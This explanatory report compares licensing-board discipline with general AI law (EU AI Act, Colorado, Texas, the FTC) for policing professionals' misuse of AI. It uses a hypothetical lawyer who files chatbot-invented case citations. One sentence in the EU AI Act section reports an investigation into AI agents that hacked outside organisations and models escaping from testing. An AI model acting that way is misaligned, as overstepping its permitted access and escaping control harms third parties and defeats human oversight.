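# Professional Licensing Bodies as Enforcers Against AI Misuse

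## How professional licensing works and where AI misuse meets it

Occupational licensing is a legal requirement to get a government licence before doing certain kinds of work. In the United States it covers doctors, lawyers, engineers, accountants, cosmetologists and many others. They make up nearly one in five workers, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants most licensing abolished. The authority that grants a licence, known as a licensing body or board, can usually also punish the holder and, as a last resort, take the licence away.

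Licensed professionals have taken up AI quickly. In a national survey presented to a conference of regulators (Sherman, 2026, *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*), 81 percent of physicians reported using AI, more than double the 2023 share. Some of this use harms clients and patients, and people disagree about who should police it. Some would leave this to licensing bodies, which already have power over the people involved. Others prefer general AI law, which applies across sectors to AI systems, or to the firms that build them (developers) and put them to use (deployers), whether or not anyone holds a licence. A third proposal is to extend licensing to AI services themselves. Which of these would police harmful use best depends a good deal on how licensing bodies work.

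### Practice acts and boards

Every US state and territory has a medical practice act, a statute that sets the requirements for practising medicine and empowers a board to enforce them. Similar laws govern other licensed professions. A person who does work that requires a licence without having one commits unauthorised practice, and many boards can penalise them or order them to stop.

States hold the power to license professionals under the Tenth Amendment to the US Constitution. According to the *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association, practicing medicine is a privilege granted by the people of a state, not an inherent right. A board can therefore withdraw a licence without proving a crime, but it must first give the holder a fair hearing and show that they broke the licence's terms. Lawyers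 answer to the courts instead. In California, the State Bar investigates and prosecutes, but only the state Supreme Court can suspend or disbar a lawyer.

According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the North Carolina Medical Board, for example, has 13 members: eight physicians, a physician assistant, a nurse practitioner and three people from outside clinical work. The governor appoints them. Licence renewals brought in 81.6% of the board's $16.2 million revenue, and application fees most of the rest, so the people it regulates provide most of its funding. Since 2020 the number of licence holders paying these fees has grown by roughly 27%, but the number of cases opened each year has grown by 76%, and in 2025 the board spent $2.5 million more than it took in.

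The Cato Institute objects to who sits on licensing boards. By its count, the law reserves a majority of votes for licence holders on about 85% of the country's more than 1,700 boards. Its main example is North Carolina's dental board, which from 2003 sent more than 45 cease-and-desist letters to businesses that whitened teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that board members who compete with their targets lose the state's immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises them. Practitioners are well placed to judge whether a competent colleague would have caught an AI model's error, but they may also be lenient with colleagues and harsh with outsiders, such as AI services.

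### A disciplinary case from start to finish

Most cases begin with a complaint. In North Carolina, patients and the public accounted for 2,383 of the 3,938 cases that the medical board opened in 2025. Others came from the board's review of malpractice cases (248) and of action by other states' boards (408). Some reporting is compulsory. The State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) includes figures for reports that courts must by law make about judicial sanctions, insurers about malpractice claims, banks about overdrawn client accounts and prosecutors about criminal charges. Lawyers must also report certain events about themselves. When a court or other body sends a matter to a licensing body (a referral), the licensing body still decides whether to act on it.

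Next comes triage. California's intake staff take up to 60 days to decide whether a complaint describes misconduct at all, and close it if it does not. Investigators then interview witnesses, subpoena bank records and collect court documents. They are looking for "clear and convincing evidence", a standard that the American Bar Association's *Rule 18* (2020) places between the ordinary civil test and the criminal one. (The Association is a voluntary body. Its model rules bind nobody until a state adopts them.)

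If the evidence is strong enough, the State Bar's prosecutors tell the lawyer they intend to file charges, and either side can ask for a confidential settlement conference before a judge. Many cases end before this stage. In fiscal year 2025 the prosecutors conditionally closed 745 minor cases through diversion, in which the lawyer accepts conditions such as training or simply receives a warning letter. If the two sides don't settle, the prosecutors file public charges in the State Bar Court, and either side can appeal the decision to a three-judge panel of the same court. Medical boards work similarly. The doctor agrees to a consent order, or the board holds a hearing and issues its own order.

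The last step is to publicize the penalty. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules for Lawyer Disciplinary Enforcement*, disciplinary counsel notifies every other jurisdiction where the lawyer is admitted and places notices of suspension and disbarment in the bar journal and a local newspaper. For doctors, the federation alerts other boards within 24 hours, according to FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*. Those boards can then impose reciprocal discipline, a penalty based on the one already imposed elsewhere.

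The disciplinary process is slow, and many cases end without discipline. California's prosecutors opened a record 21,205 cases in fiscal year 2025 and obtained discipline against 154 lawyers that year. These figures do not give a conviction rate, because several complaints may concern one lawyer and cases run across years. Cases that reached the State Bar Court had taken 757 days on average to get there, up from 517 in 2020. One lawyer whom the State Bar charged in 2016 with misconduct over an elderly client's assets lost his licence only in 2025. Regulators in both professions can act faster by temporarily suspending someone while the case continues, but only if there is an immediate threat of harm.

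### The ladder of penalties

Penalties run from a private warning to removal. The table follows the order in the North Carolina Medical Board's *Private and Public Board Actions in Increasing Order of Severity* (2026). It also gives the board's count for 2025 and the nearest equivalent for lawyers in the American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*.

| Step for doctors in North Carolina | Number in 2025 | Nearest step for lawyers |
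|---|---|---|
| Private letter of concern | 459 | Admonition (private) |
| Public letter of concern | 78 | None |
| Reprimand | 36 | Reprimand, or public censure |
| Conditions or limits on the licence | 66 | Probation |
| Suspension | 19 | Suspension, generally for six months or more |
| Revocation | 10 | Disbarment, with no application to return for five years |

North Carolina does not count either kind of letter as discipline, whereas an admonition to a lawyer is private discipline. Another 1,723 cases ended with no formal action. The board assessed only six fines all year.

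A lawyer's sanction depends on four factors: the duty broken, the lawyer's state of mind, the injury, and any aggravating or mitigating circumstances. State of mind matters a great deal. When a lawyer gives a court a false document, the Association's standards generally call for disbarment if the lawyer intended to deceive and serious harm follows, and suspension if the lawyer knew about the falsehood and didn't correct it. Negligence generally leads to a reprimand, or only an admonition for an isolated lapse that did little damage. Most lawyers who file material invented by a chatbot will plead negligence, which points to the lighter sanctions under the standards.

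### One mistake, four kinds of accountability

News coverage often fails to distinguish between court sanctions, malpractice claims, professional discipline and criminal charges. A hypothetical example can show the differences. Ms Moran, a lawyer, represents a man who injured his hand in a factory, and the factory's owner has asked the court to throw out his claim. Moran has a chatbot draft the reply, signs it without checking it and files it. Three of the cases it cites do not exist. The judge finds out and dismisses the claim, and by then the deadline for a new one has passed.

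The judge can act first by imposing a court sanction, such as ordering Moran to pay what the other side spent searching for the three cases. That may take only weeks, but it doesn't affect Moran's licence, and she can appear in another courtroom the next morning. Her licence comes into question only if somebody tells the licensing body.

Her client can sue for malpractice, but he has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that she was careless and that her carelessness made him lose a claim worth money. If he wins, he gets compensation, probably from her insurer. A settlement would be weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because insurers sometimes settle based on the terms of the policy, whatever the merits of the claim, as FSMB points out about doctors.

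A disciplinary body instead considers whether the public and the courts are safe with Moran in practice. It can discipline her even if her client lost nothing, though a small injury lowers the penalty, and the client should not expect damages from the process. Besides the queue, the case may also be delayed because the body can put it on hold while related civil or criminal litigation runs.

A criminal charge is unlikely on these facts, since carelessness in drafting is not normally a crime. But if the judge asked for copies of the three decisions, and Moran had the chatbot write them and swore that they were genuine, a prosecutor might have a case for false swearing, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction would give the licensing body grounds for suspension or disbarment.

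### What counts as AI misuse

AI misuse here means using an AI system for the work of a regulated profession in a way that breaks a duty owed to a client, a patient, a court or the public. Voice-cloning fraud and similar schemes fall outside this definition unless they involve such work. It includes people without a licence who use a chatbot to do a professional's work, though licensing boards may have no authority over them. It covers four types of conduct, and a case can involve more than one.

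Moran's kind of misuse, passing off unchecked AI output as professional work, is the best known. Its typical sign is a fabricated citation, a reference to a case, quotation or source that does not exist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed that a model trained to predict the next word will make errors on one-off facts, such as the page number of a particular judgment, because it cannot learn them from recurring patterns in its training text. Later training does not fix this, because most of the tests developers use to tune their models work like school exams, a comparison made by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A guess may score a point, but a blank answer never does.

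How often AI models invent references depends heavily on the model. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, prompted 26 models to supply a missing reference in 69 biomedical passages. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper in four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The models had no web search, so these rates don't apply to research tools that look references up, and the rates for court citations may also differ. Errors in references to real papers are perhaps more worrying for a busy professional, because checking that the paper exists would not catch them. When the paper was real and its identifier worked, the list of authors was wrong about half the time, usually because invented co-authors followed a genuine first author.

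Professionals can also misuse AI by giving it confidential data. A lawyer who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot may disclose it to the company that runs the service, and the finished letter won't show that this happened. The American Bar Association already bases the penalty for such a breach on the lawyer's state of mind. The penalty is generally suspension for a knowing disclosure that injures the client and a reprimand for a negligent one.

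Concealing AI use can be a breach even when the work is good. Sherman, a lawyer speaking for himself and not for the medical boards' federation, counts it as misrepresentation when a practitioner lets a patient believe that a human did the work.

The hardest type of misuse to identify is the use of AI in place of the professional's own judgement. A doctor may read every line of a model's treatment plan, find no factual error and adopt it without thinking about the patient. In engineering, the duty at stake is called responsible charge. Engineers must directly control and personally supervise any work that bears their seal, but the seal doesn't show whether they did.

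### Five tests for an enforcer

Whoever polices AI misuse, whether a board, a court or a government agency with an AI statute to enforce, has to manage five things.

1. *Does the enforcer see the misuse?* Opposing counsel can look up a fabricated case in minutes. A patient can't tell whether the doctor thought about the plan. Even a complaint that arrives may go unrecognised: Sherman asked his audience whether their intake process would know an AI-related complaint if it came in tomorrow.
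2. *Can it reach the person responsible?* A board's authority extends to the licence holder. Whether it extends to the tool, or to the company that sold it, depends on the wording of the statute.
3. *Does it act in time?* A lawyer who files one bad brief may file ten more during the 757 days that an average California case takes to reach the State Bar Court.
4. *Does the penalty fit?* It should distinguish an isolated lapse from a habit, and carelessness from a lie told to cover it up.
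5. *Does it deter?* Specific deterrence means discouraging the punished person from doing it again, and general deterrence means discouraging everyone else. A private letter may achieve the former. It can do little for the latter, because nobody else knows about it.

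## The case for relying on professional boards

People who would leave AI misuse to licensing bodies point out that a professional's duties apply to the person and the work, whatever tool the person used. Ms Moran, the lawyer whose chatbot invented three cases, owed her client competent work and owed the court candour, which means not misleading it about the law or the facts. She would have broken the same duties if a trainee had invented the cases, and probably her duty to supervise the trainee as well. If she pasted her client's medical records into a public chatbot, she broke her duty of confidentiality, just as she would have by leaving them on a train. A licensing body can discipline her without defining AI or finding out how the model works.

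### Who says the existing rules suffice

Seana Willing, who prosecutes lawyers' misconduct as the Texas state bar's chief disciplinary counsel, told the ABA Journal in mid-2026 that the existing rules are "sufficient" and that AI raises the same issues as other technology. Lucian Pera, a Memphis lawyer who sat on a commission that revised the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, said the consensus among ethics specialists is that "the rules are just fine, thank you very much". Ryan Groff, who lectures on legal technology in Boston, noted that the Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI relied on existing duties, because lawyers already had to understand the benefits and risks of the technology they use.

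Accountants have also been given this message. In *AI in practice*, Menzies (2026), director of practice at the Scottish accountancy institute ICAS, treated a recent English High Court judgment as a warning to the institute's members. He wrote that AI may help with the work, but the professional remains responsible for its accuracy.

Some regulators have added wording on AI anyway, and California has proposed telling lawyers to verify every citation. David Majchrzak, president of the Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers, says these comments only clarify existing obligations. They may still be useful, because a duty of competence doesn't settle whether Moran may paste a redacted file into a chatbot. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, says lawyers often ask for more regulation because they want that kind of certainty. Jean Cha, a former California bar prosecutor who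 now defends lawyers, thinks discipline has been harsh on those who don't fully grasp AI's pitfalls, especially in small firms. She objects to the lack of fair warning but doesn't argue that lawyers may file invented cases.

Most of these people work within the system they describe, and all of them were talking about professionals who use AI. That leaves open whether the rules are enough when a chatbot advises the public directly.

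### What a licence adds

A licence also gives the enforcer a named person to hold responsible, such as the lawyer who signs a contract or the engineer who seals a drawing. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a Vanderbilt law professor and a critic of licensing boards, said in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that when ChatGPT writes a contract for someone, it is hard to know whether to pursue the person who typed the prompt or OpenAI, which built the model.

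That person also has a lot to lose. A fine of a few thousand dollars might cost a busy lawyer a few days' income, while a six-month suspension costs half a year's, plus the clients who don't come back. A doctor can't treat losing a licence as a cost of doing business, the way a large company can treat fines. The strength of this threat depends on how often boards carry it out, and North Carolina's medical board revoked only ten licences in 2025, across all types of misconduct.

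Supporters also want professionals to be judged by their peers. In *Licensing Board "Reform"*, the Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing (ARPL), which campaigns on behalf of licensed professions, describes board members as volunteers with deep knowledge of their subject who cost the public nothing and are the best qualified people to set standards. Judging whether a doctor relied too heavily on a model's treatment plan does seem to require another doctor.

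Finally, boards can act without waiting for a new statute, and professional standards can change as practice does. *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, a Bloomberg Government article, explains that the law has long enforced the health professions' own standards because the professions seem best placed to make judgements under uncertainty and adjust as the science evolves. This flexibility matters with AI because the standard may reverse. A lawyer can breach the duty of competence today by trusting a chatbot too much, but Allensworth expects that being unable to use these tools will soon be malpractice. A board can apply the same duty in both situations.

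### Haupt's argument

*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) makes the fullest legal argument for this approach. Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University, argues that clients have to trust professionals' advice because they lack the knowledge they need for important decisions. The law protects that trust through licensing and discipline, free-speech doctrine, fiduciary duties of loyalty and care, malpractice liability and ethics codes. Haupt argues that AI doesn't change the client's need for good advice. She adopts the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea that technology mediates relations between people, and concludes that the law should focus on the people.

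She then asks whether each protection still works when a machine supplies some or all of the advice. For the most part, she thinks it does:

- *Licensing* exists to ensure competence, which clients need whoever advises them.
- *Free speech* is no defence for a professional whose advice falls below the profession's standard, and she would treat advice from AI the same way.
- *Fiduciary duties* should apply in full to AI that does a professional's job. Balkin had proposed a narrower set for companies that hold people's data.
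- *Malpractice law* takes its standard from the practice of the profession. She leaves open what that standard should be once AI diagnoses better than doctors.
- *Ethics codes* in the professions come with some means of enforcement, which general codes of AI ethics tend to lack.

Discipline is the exception, because the threat of suspension may make a doctor more careful but won't change how a model behaves. Regulators could try disciplining the programmers instead, but the more a system's behaviour comes from machine learning, the less this would help. Haupt therefore places the duties on the professional who uses the AI and wants regulators to ensure these users are competent. In her view, a licensed professional who doesn't understand technology isn't qualified to supervise AI.

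Haupt would also leave this regulation to the states. She points out that courts have moved from local standards of medical care to a national one without taking malpractice law away from the states, so state regulation need not produce fifty different sets of rules. People who argue that the federal government has more expertise usually mean expertise in AI, she says, but regulating professional advice also takes expertise in the profession.

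Haupt's argument supports relying on boards only when a professional supervises the AI. Where AI advises people unsupervised, she wants the system itself to be licensed in advance. In 2019 she could treat that case as secondary because AI rarely gave advice on its own. Now anyone can ask a chatbot to draft a contract, so her reasoning supports disciplining Moran when he uses AI for a client, but licensing the chatbot when the client asks it instead.

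The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) also raises a constitutional problem for Haupt's theory. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and the Court ruled that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech because of its viewpoint. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented alone, relying heavily on Haupt's earlier work, according to Northeastern Law Magazine's *Haupt's Scholarship Cited in Supreme Court Dissent*. Haupt and the constitutional scholar Robert Post replied in Verfassungsblog's *Marketplace of Malpractice* (2026) that lawyers do nothing but talk, and that any rule separating competent from incompetent advice is based on viewpoint. They think the decision puts the whole framework of professional regulation in doubt.

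Boards may still be able to discipline most AI misuse after *Chiles v. Salazar*. According to an analysis on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, boards can apparently still discipline practitioners case by case when talk therapy harms a patient. The ruling is a greater threat to general rules about what professionals may say. Most discipline for AI misuse would be case by case, and a ban on citing nonexistent court cases hardly favours one viewpoint over another.

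### Boards run by competitors

Critics object that boards consist largely of the people they regulate. The leading example is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a Supreme Court case about teeth whitening. By law, six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. By 2003, non-dentists in the state had begun whitening teeth at lower prices. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about possible harm to customers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in this period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

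In 2006 the board began sending cease-and-desist letters to non-dentists who offered teeth whitening and to manufacturers of whitening products. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, though the state's Dental Practice Act didn't mention whitening. The board also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling the whitening businesses, and non-dentists stopped offering the service. When the Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case, the board claimed the immunity that states have from antitrust law.

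The Court rejected that claim by six votes to three because the state had not actively supervised the board. Active supervision means that a state official who is not a competitor reviews the substance of a decision and can veto or change it. The Court was concerned that people in the dentists' position may confuse their own interests with the public's, but it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

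An AI company that offers cheap legal or medical help is in much the same position as the teeth whiteners. Allensworth saw Tennessee's board for alarm installers treat a programmer as an unlicensed installer because he sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals. The programmer said the months it would have taken to get a licence effectively shut down his business.

The Cato Institute argues that little has changed since 2015. No state has reduced dentists' control of its dental board, and three have increased the number of seats held by people with conflicts of interest. It also cites research from several states in which boards often put more effort into pursuing unlicensed people than licence holders who did poor work. It wants ordinary state agencies to take over enforcement and any remaining boards to do mostly administrative work, such as running exams and collecting fees.

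Critics also suspect boards of going easy on colleagues. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2025) points out that judges and juries decide most American legal cases, while boards of fellow professionals make the final decisions on discipline. The paper compares disciplinary outcomes in one US state with those in the United Kingdom, where the system demands more legal expertise, more guidance on decisions and more input from people outside the profession. It describes the British outcomes as "more appropriately harsh". One state can't represent all fifty, and what counts as appropriate is partly a matter of opinion, but the comparison suggests that the design of a disciplinary system affects how strict it is.

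Defenders of the boards can use the same comparison to argue for reforming rather than replacing them. The Supreme Court left room for this, saying that states may see real benefits in staffing agencies with experts and can keep their boards' immunity by supervising them. Its decision matters much less when a board disciplines its own licence holders for bad work, since that seldom shuts a rival trade out of the market.

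ARPL accepts outside help only with routine tasks. Its white paper (ARPL, 2025) lists jobs that a central agency could do because they need no expertise in the profession, such as processing renewals and deciding whether a consumer's complaint deserves investigation. Having the agency screen complaints would make it harder for board members to protect their friends. But screening is hard to call routine when a complaint involves AI, because a clerk who doesn't know what AI misuse looks like may close the complaint before any expert sees it.

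### Skill and staff

Boards may also lack the skill or staff to deal with AI. Allensworth thinks board members are "super-expert in their profession" but not in regulation, which makes them slow to respond to new technology. Cha suspects that the State Bar of California does not yet fully understand AI.

The best evidence on what regulators think comes from Canada. In *Regulating in a Digital Age*, Adams and Leslie (2026) collected 119 survey responses from people who work at or with professional regulators and interviewed 12 of them. Most respondents came from health regulators, and the rest from fields including law, engineering and accounting. More than half said their organisation had revised its standards of practice since 2020 in response to technology, and about another quarter were making or planning revisions. Only 31% found it difficult to keep up with the pace of change.

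These answers are less reassuring than they sound because much of the activity concerned video appointments and social media. Most regulators were still unsure how to regulate professionals' use of AI. One interviewee said, "We have no policies around AI at all yet. Or thoughts." Only 16% of respondents agreed that AI would make it easier for regulators to govern practice, and most thought technology had increased unlicensed practice.

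Regulators with more than 10,000 registrants were the least likely to have changed their standards, so money and staff may not be the main obstacle. But the survey was small, several respondents may have worked for the same regulator, and regulators were describing their own performance. The researchers warn that the results can't be generalised to all regulators. They also collected the data between January and April 2024, so the results may be out of date.

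Regulators that lack expertise can copy each other's guidance. Adams and Leslie report that 40 state legal regulators in the United States have adopted the American Bar Association's model wording on technological competence, and they suggest Australian guidance on AI in health care as a model for others. Shared wording saves drafting time but doesn't reduce the work of investigating complaints. North Carolina's medical board, whose caseload has grown far faster than the number of licence holders paying its fees, would still need more investigators.

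### What the position predicts

If Willing and Pera are right, boards should be able to punish AI misuse under their ordinary rules. We should then expect few complaints to fail because no rule covers AI, and penalties to resemble those for similar misconduct without it. We should also expect boards to discipline lawyers fairly regularly when a court finds fabricated citations in a filing, since the lawyer signed it.

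If the threat to their licences deters professionals, misuse should become rarer relative to how much they use AI. The raw number of cases is not a reliable test of this, because wider use alone could keep it rising. Peer judgement should be useful mainly in medicine and engineering, where boards would have to recognise misuse that a patient or a building's owner would miss.

The critics predict different outcomes. If boards protect their own licence holders, those who misuse AI will mostly receive private warnings, while AI companies get cease-and-desist letters. If boards lack skill and staff, complaints involving AI will wait in the queue or be closed without anyone noticing AI's role.

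## The case for general AI law and its record so far

Even a strict, well-staffed board can discipline only the people it licenses, and much of the harm from AI starts with people and companies it doesn't license. Suppose a clinic buys a triage tool, software that ranks patients by how urgently they need care, and the tool ranks women with heart attacks too low. A medical board can discipline a doctor who followed the ranking without thinking. It has no power over the developer, which trained the tool mostly on data from men, and usually none over the company that owns the clinic and told staff to follow the tool. The tool also makes the same mistake in every other clinic that bought it. Supporters of general AI law want to put legal duties on developers and owners like these.

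### Why start with the companies

Most people who use AI at work have no professional licence that a board could revoke, including most recruiters who screen applicants with AI and most landlords who use it to choose tenants. Boards also have little power over people who use a chatbot to write their own court papers.

General law can also act before anyone gets hurt, whereas licensing boards mostly wait for a complaint. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most ambitious attempt. It imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Before selling one, a developer must look for risks and reduce them, check its training data, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. A developer that did this properly would probably notice that its triage tool failed women.

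A legislature can also fine a company in proportion to its turnover, whereas a licensing board's most severe penalty, removal from the profession, has no effect on a company that isn't licensed. A single statute should produce more consistent outcomes than over 1,700 American boards, which might judge doctors differently for relying on the same tool.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Much of this view goes back to Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, was responding to a fashion for statements of principle. At least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had settled on ones close to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and treating people fairly. He argued that medicine's principles work because of the institutions behind them, and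 that AI development lacked four things medicine has:

- *A shared aim.* Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. A company that develops AI owes its main duty to its shareholders.
- *A professional history.* Medicine developed its standards over centuries and revised them after its worst failures. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable account of what a good developer does.
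- *Proven methods.* Ethics committees, professional societies and past cases help doctors turn principles into daily practice. Developers had to decide for themselves what a word like "fair" required.
- *Accountability.* A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim and lose the licence to practise. A programmer whose professional association expels them can carry on programming.

Mittelstadt cited research in which codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) drew a similar lesson from an experiment that gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. The experiment found no evidence that a leading computing association's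 code influenced their decisions. The paper concluded that the industry needs regulation, because a society without a regulated profession of developers has nobody on whom to impose its standards.

Mittelstadt's argument for regulating developers is a good one, but it also supports medical boards, since he treats them as part of what makes medicine trustworthy. It gives no reason to bypass them when a doctor misuses AI. Not all of his remedies support general law. He wanted binding accountability for companies and thought that blaming unethical individuals distracted from unethical businesses, but he also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, which is closer to the third position in this debate.

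In 2019 Mittelstadt wrote that AI had no unified regulatory framework. The EU now has one, with fines large enough to worry a big company. But the AI Act doesn't oblige developers to put users' interests first, and nobody needs a licence to build an AI model. Developers also still lack methods, because European standards bodies have been slow to write the technical standards that would tell them how to comply.

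### What is in force

Four regimes show how far general law has come. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | Partly in force |
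| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | The state attorney general alone | $20,000 per violation | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | The state attorney general, after whom licensing agencies can add penalties | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day for a continuing one | In force since January 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually no fine for a first offence; more than $50,000 for each breach of an earlier order | In force |

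### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies in stages. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, followed that August. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

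The high-risk duties, which matter most for professional work, have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026, but days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. A system on sale before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the duties unless its design changes significantly. This gives developers some reason to launch a triage tool early and then avoid major changes to it.

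The amendment also weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that staff understood the AI they used, and now must only take measures to support that understanding. But lawmakers also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

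The Act's claim to apply evenly looks weaker in practice, because national authorities enforce much of it. EU countries had to appoint these authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act, found that the choice of authorities was clear in nine countries, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. The law firm CMS puts the number of authorities at about 2,000 and warns of fragmentation (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). There are fewer American licensing boards than that, though all 2,000 authorities apply the same text.

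The amendment moves some of this work to the Commission's AI Office, which will supervise AI systems, such as chatbots, that run on their developer's own general-purpose model. A law firm or clinic that uses such a chatbot still answers to its national authority.

The EU AI Act's first enforcement test does not involve professional work. In October 2026 the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. By late November the Commission was still requesting information and had fined neither company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules, including fines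 and removal from the market.

### Colorado's rewrite

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Colorado's 2024 statute was the first in the United States to impose broad duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. It never took effect. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court, and a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement at the parties' joint request. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the state House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel. The replacement will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it.

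The replacement drops the two parts of the old law that did most to prevent harm. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that companies no longer have to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI, or to assess the system's impact every year. The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company must tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them, in fields such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the AI's role within 30 days and let them correct their data. It must also offer a review by a person who doesn't simply defer to the system, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

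Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be fixed, the company gets 60 days to do so before facing a case, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries are exempt and that people can't sue companies that violate their new rights. Neither version of the law has been in force, so Colorado has no cases or penalties to report.

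### Texas and the consumer-protection record

Texas legislators also began with a bill like Colorado's, but they narrowed it before passing it in 2025. The Act mostly bans developing or deploying AI with certain aims, such as encouraging suicide or crime, or unlawfully discriminating. As in Colorado, a company has 60 days to fix a violation. No penalty under the Act has become widely known.

If a court finds that a state licence holder broke the Act's bans and the attorney general recommends further action, the agency that issued the licence can suspend or revoke it and impose a penalty of up to $100,000. Texas therefore treats licensing bodies as a second enforcer. They do not have to prove how an AI system worked, but they cannot use these powers until the attorney general has won in court.

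Texas's best-known AI case used an older consumer-protection law. In September 2024 the attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised that its software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 summaries, and the attorney general alleged the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid nothing and agreed to explain its accuracy figures.

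The FTC can act against any company that deceives consumers, whether or not it uses AI. Its best-known case over AI in professional work concerned DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to a service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer and hadn't employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. In an order completed in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits and stop claiming to match a human lawyer without evidence. No bar could have suspended DoNotPay, because it had no licence. But the order penalised the company's advertising, so a company that gave equally bad legal advice without making such claims might have avoided a penalty.

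Other consumer cases have ended in larger payments. The web accessibility company accessiBe agreed in 2025 to pay $1 million over its claims that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. The student lender Earnest agreed the same year to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, partly over allegations that it had failed to test its AI lending model for discrimination. State officials have also used consumer law against chatbots that pose as therapists.

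This kind of enforcement depends heavily on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC, citing the Trump administration's AI policy, cancelled its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. A licensing body's decisions can also change when its members do, but its core duties stay in the practice act or the profession's rules.

### Test one: the brief with invented cases

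Ms Moran, the lawyer who filed three invented cases, would have little to fear from any of these laws.

Her chatbot would not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's list covers AI that courts use to research and interpret the law but not AI that lawyers use to argue before them. Her firm, as a deployer, has the weakened AI literacy duty. If it gave her no training at all, a national authority could act against it, but the invented cases themselves would not breach the Act. The chatbot's developer has duties concerning documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, large-scale risks, but none requires every answer to be true.

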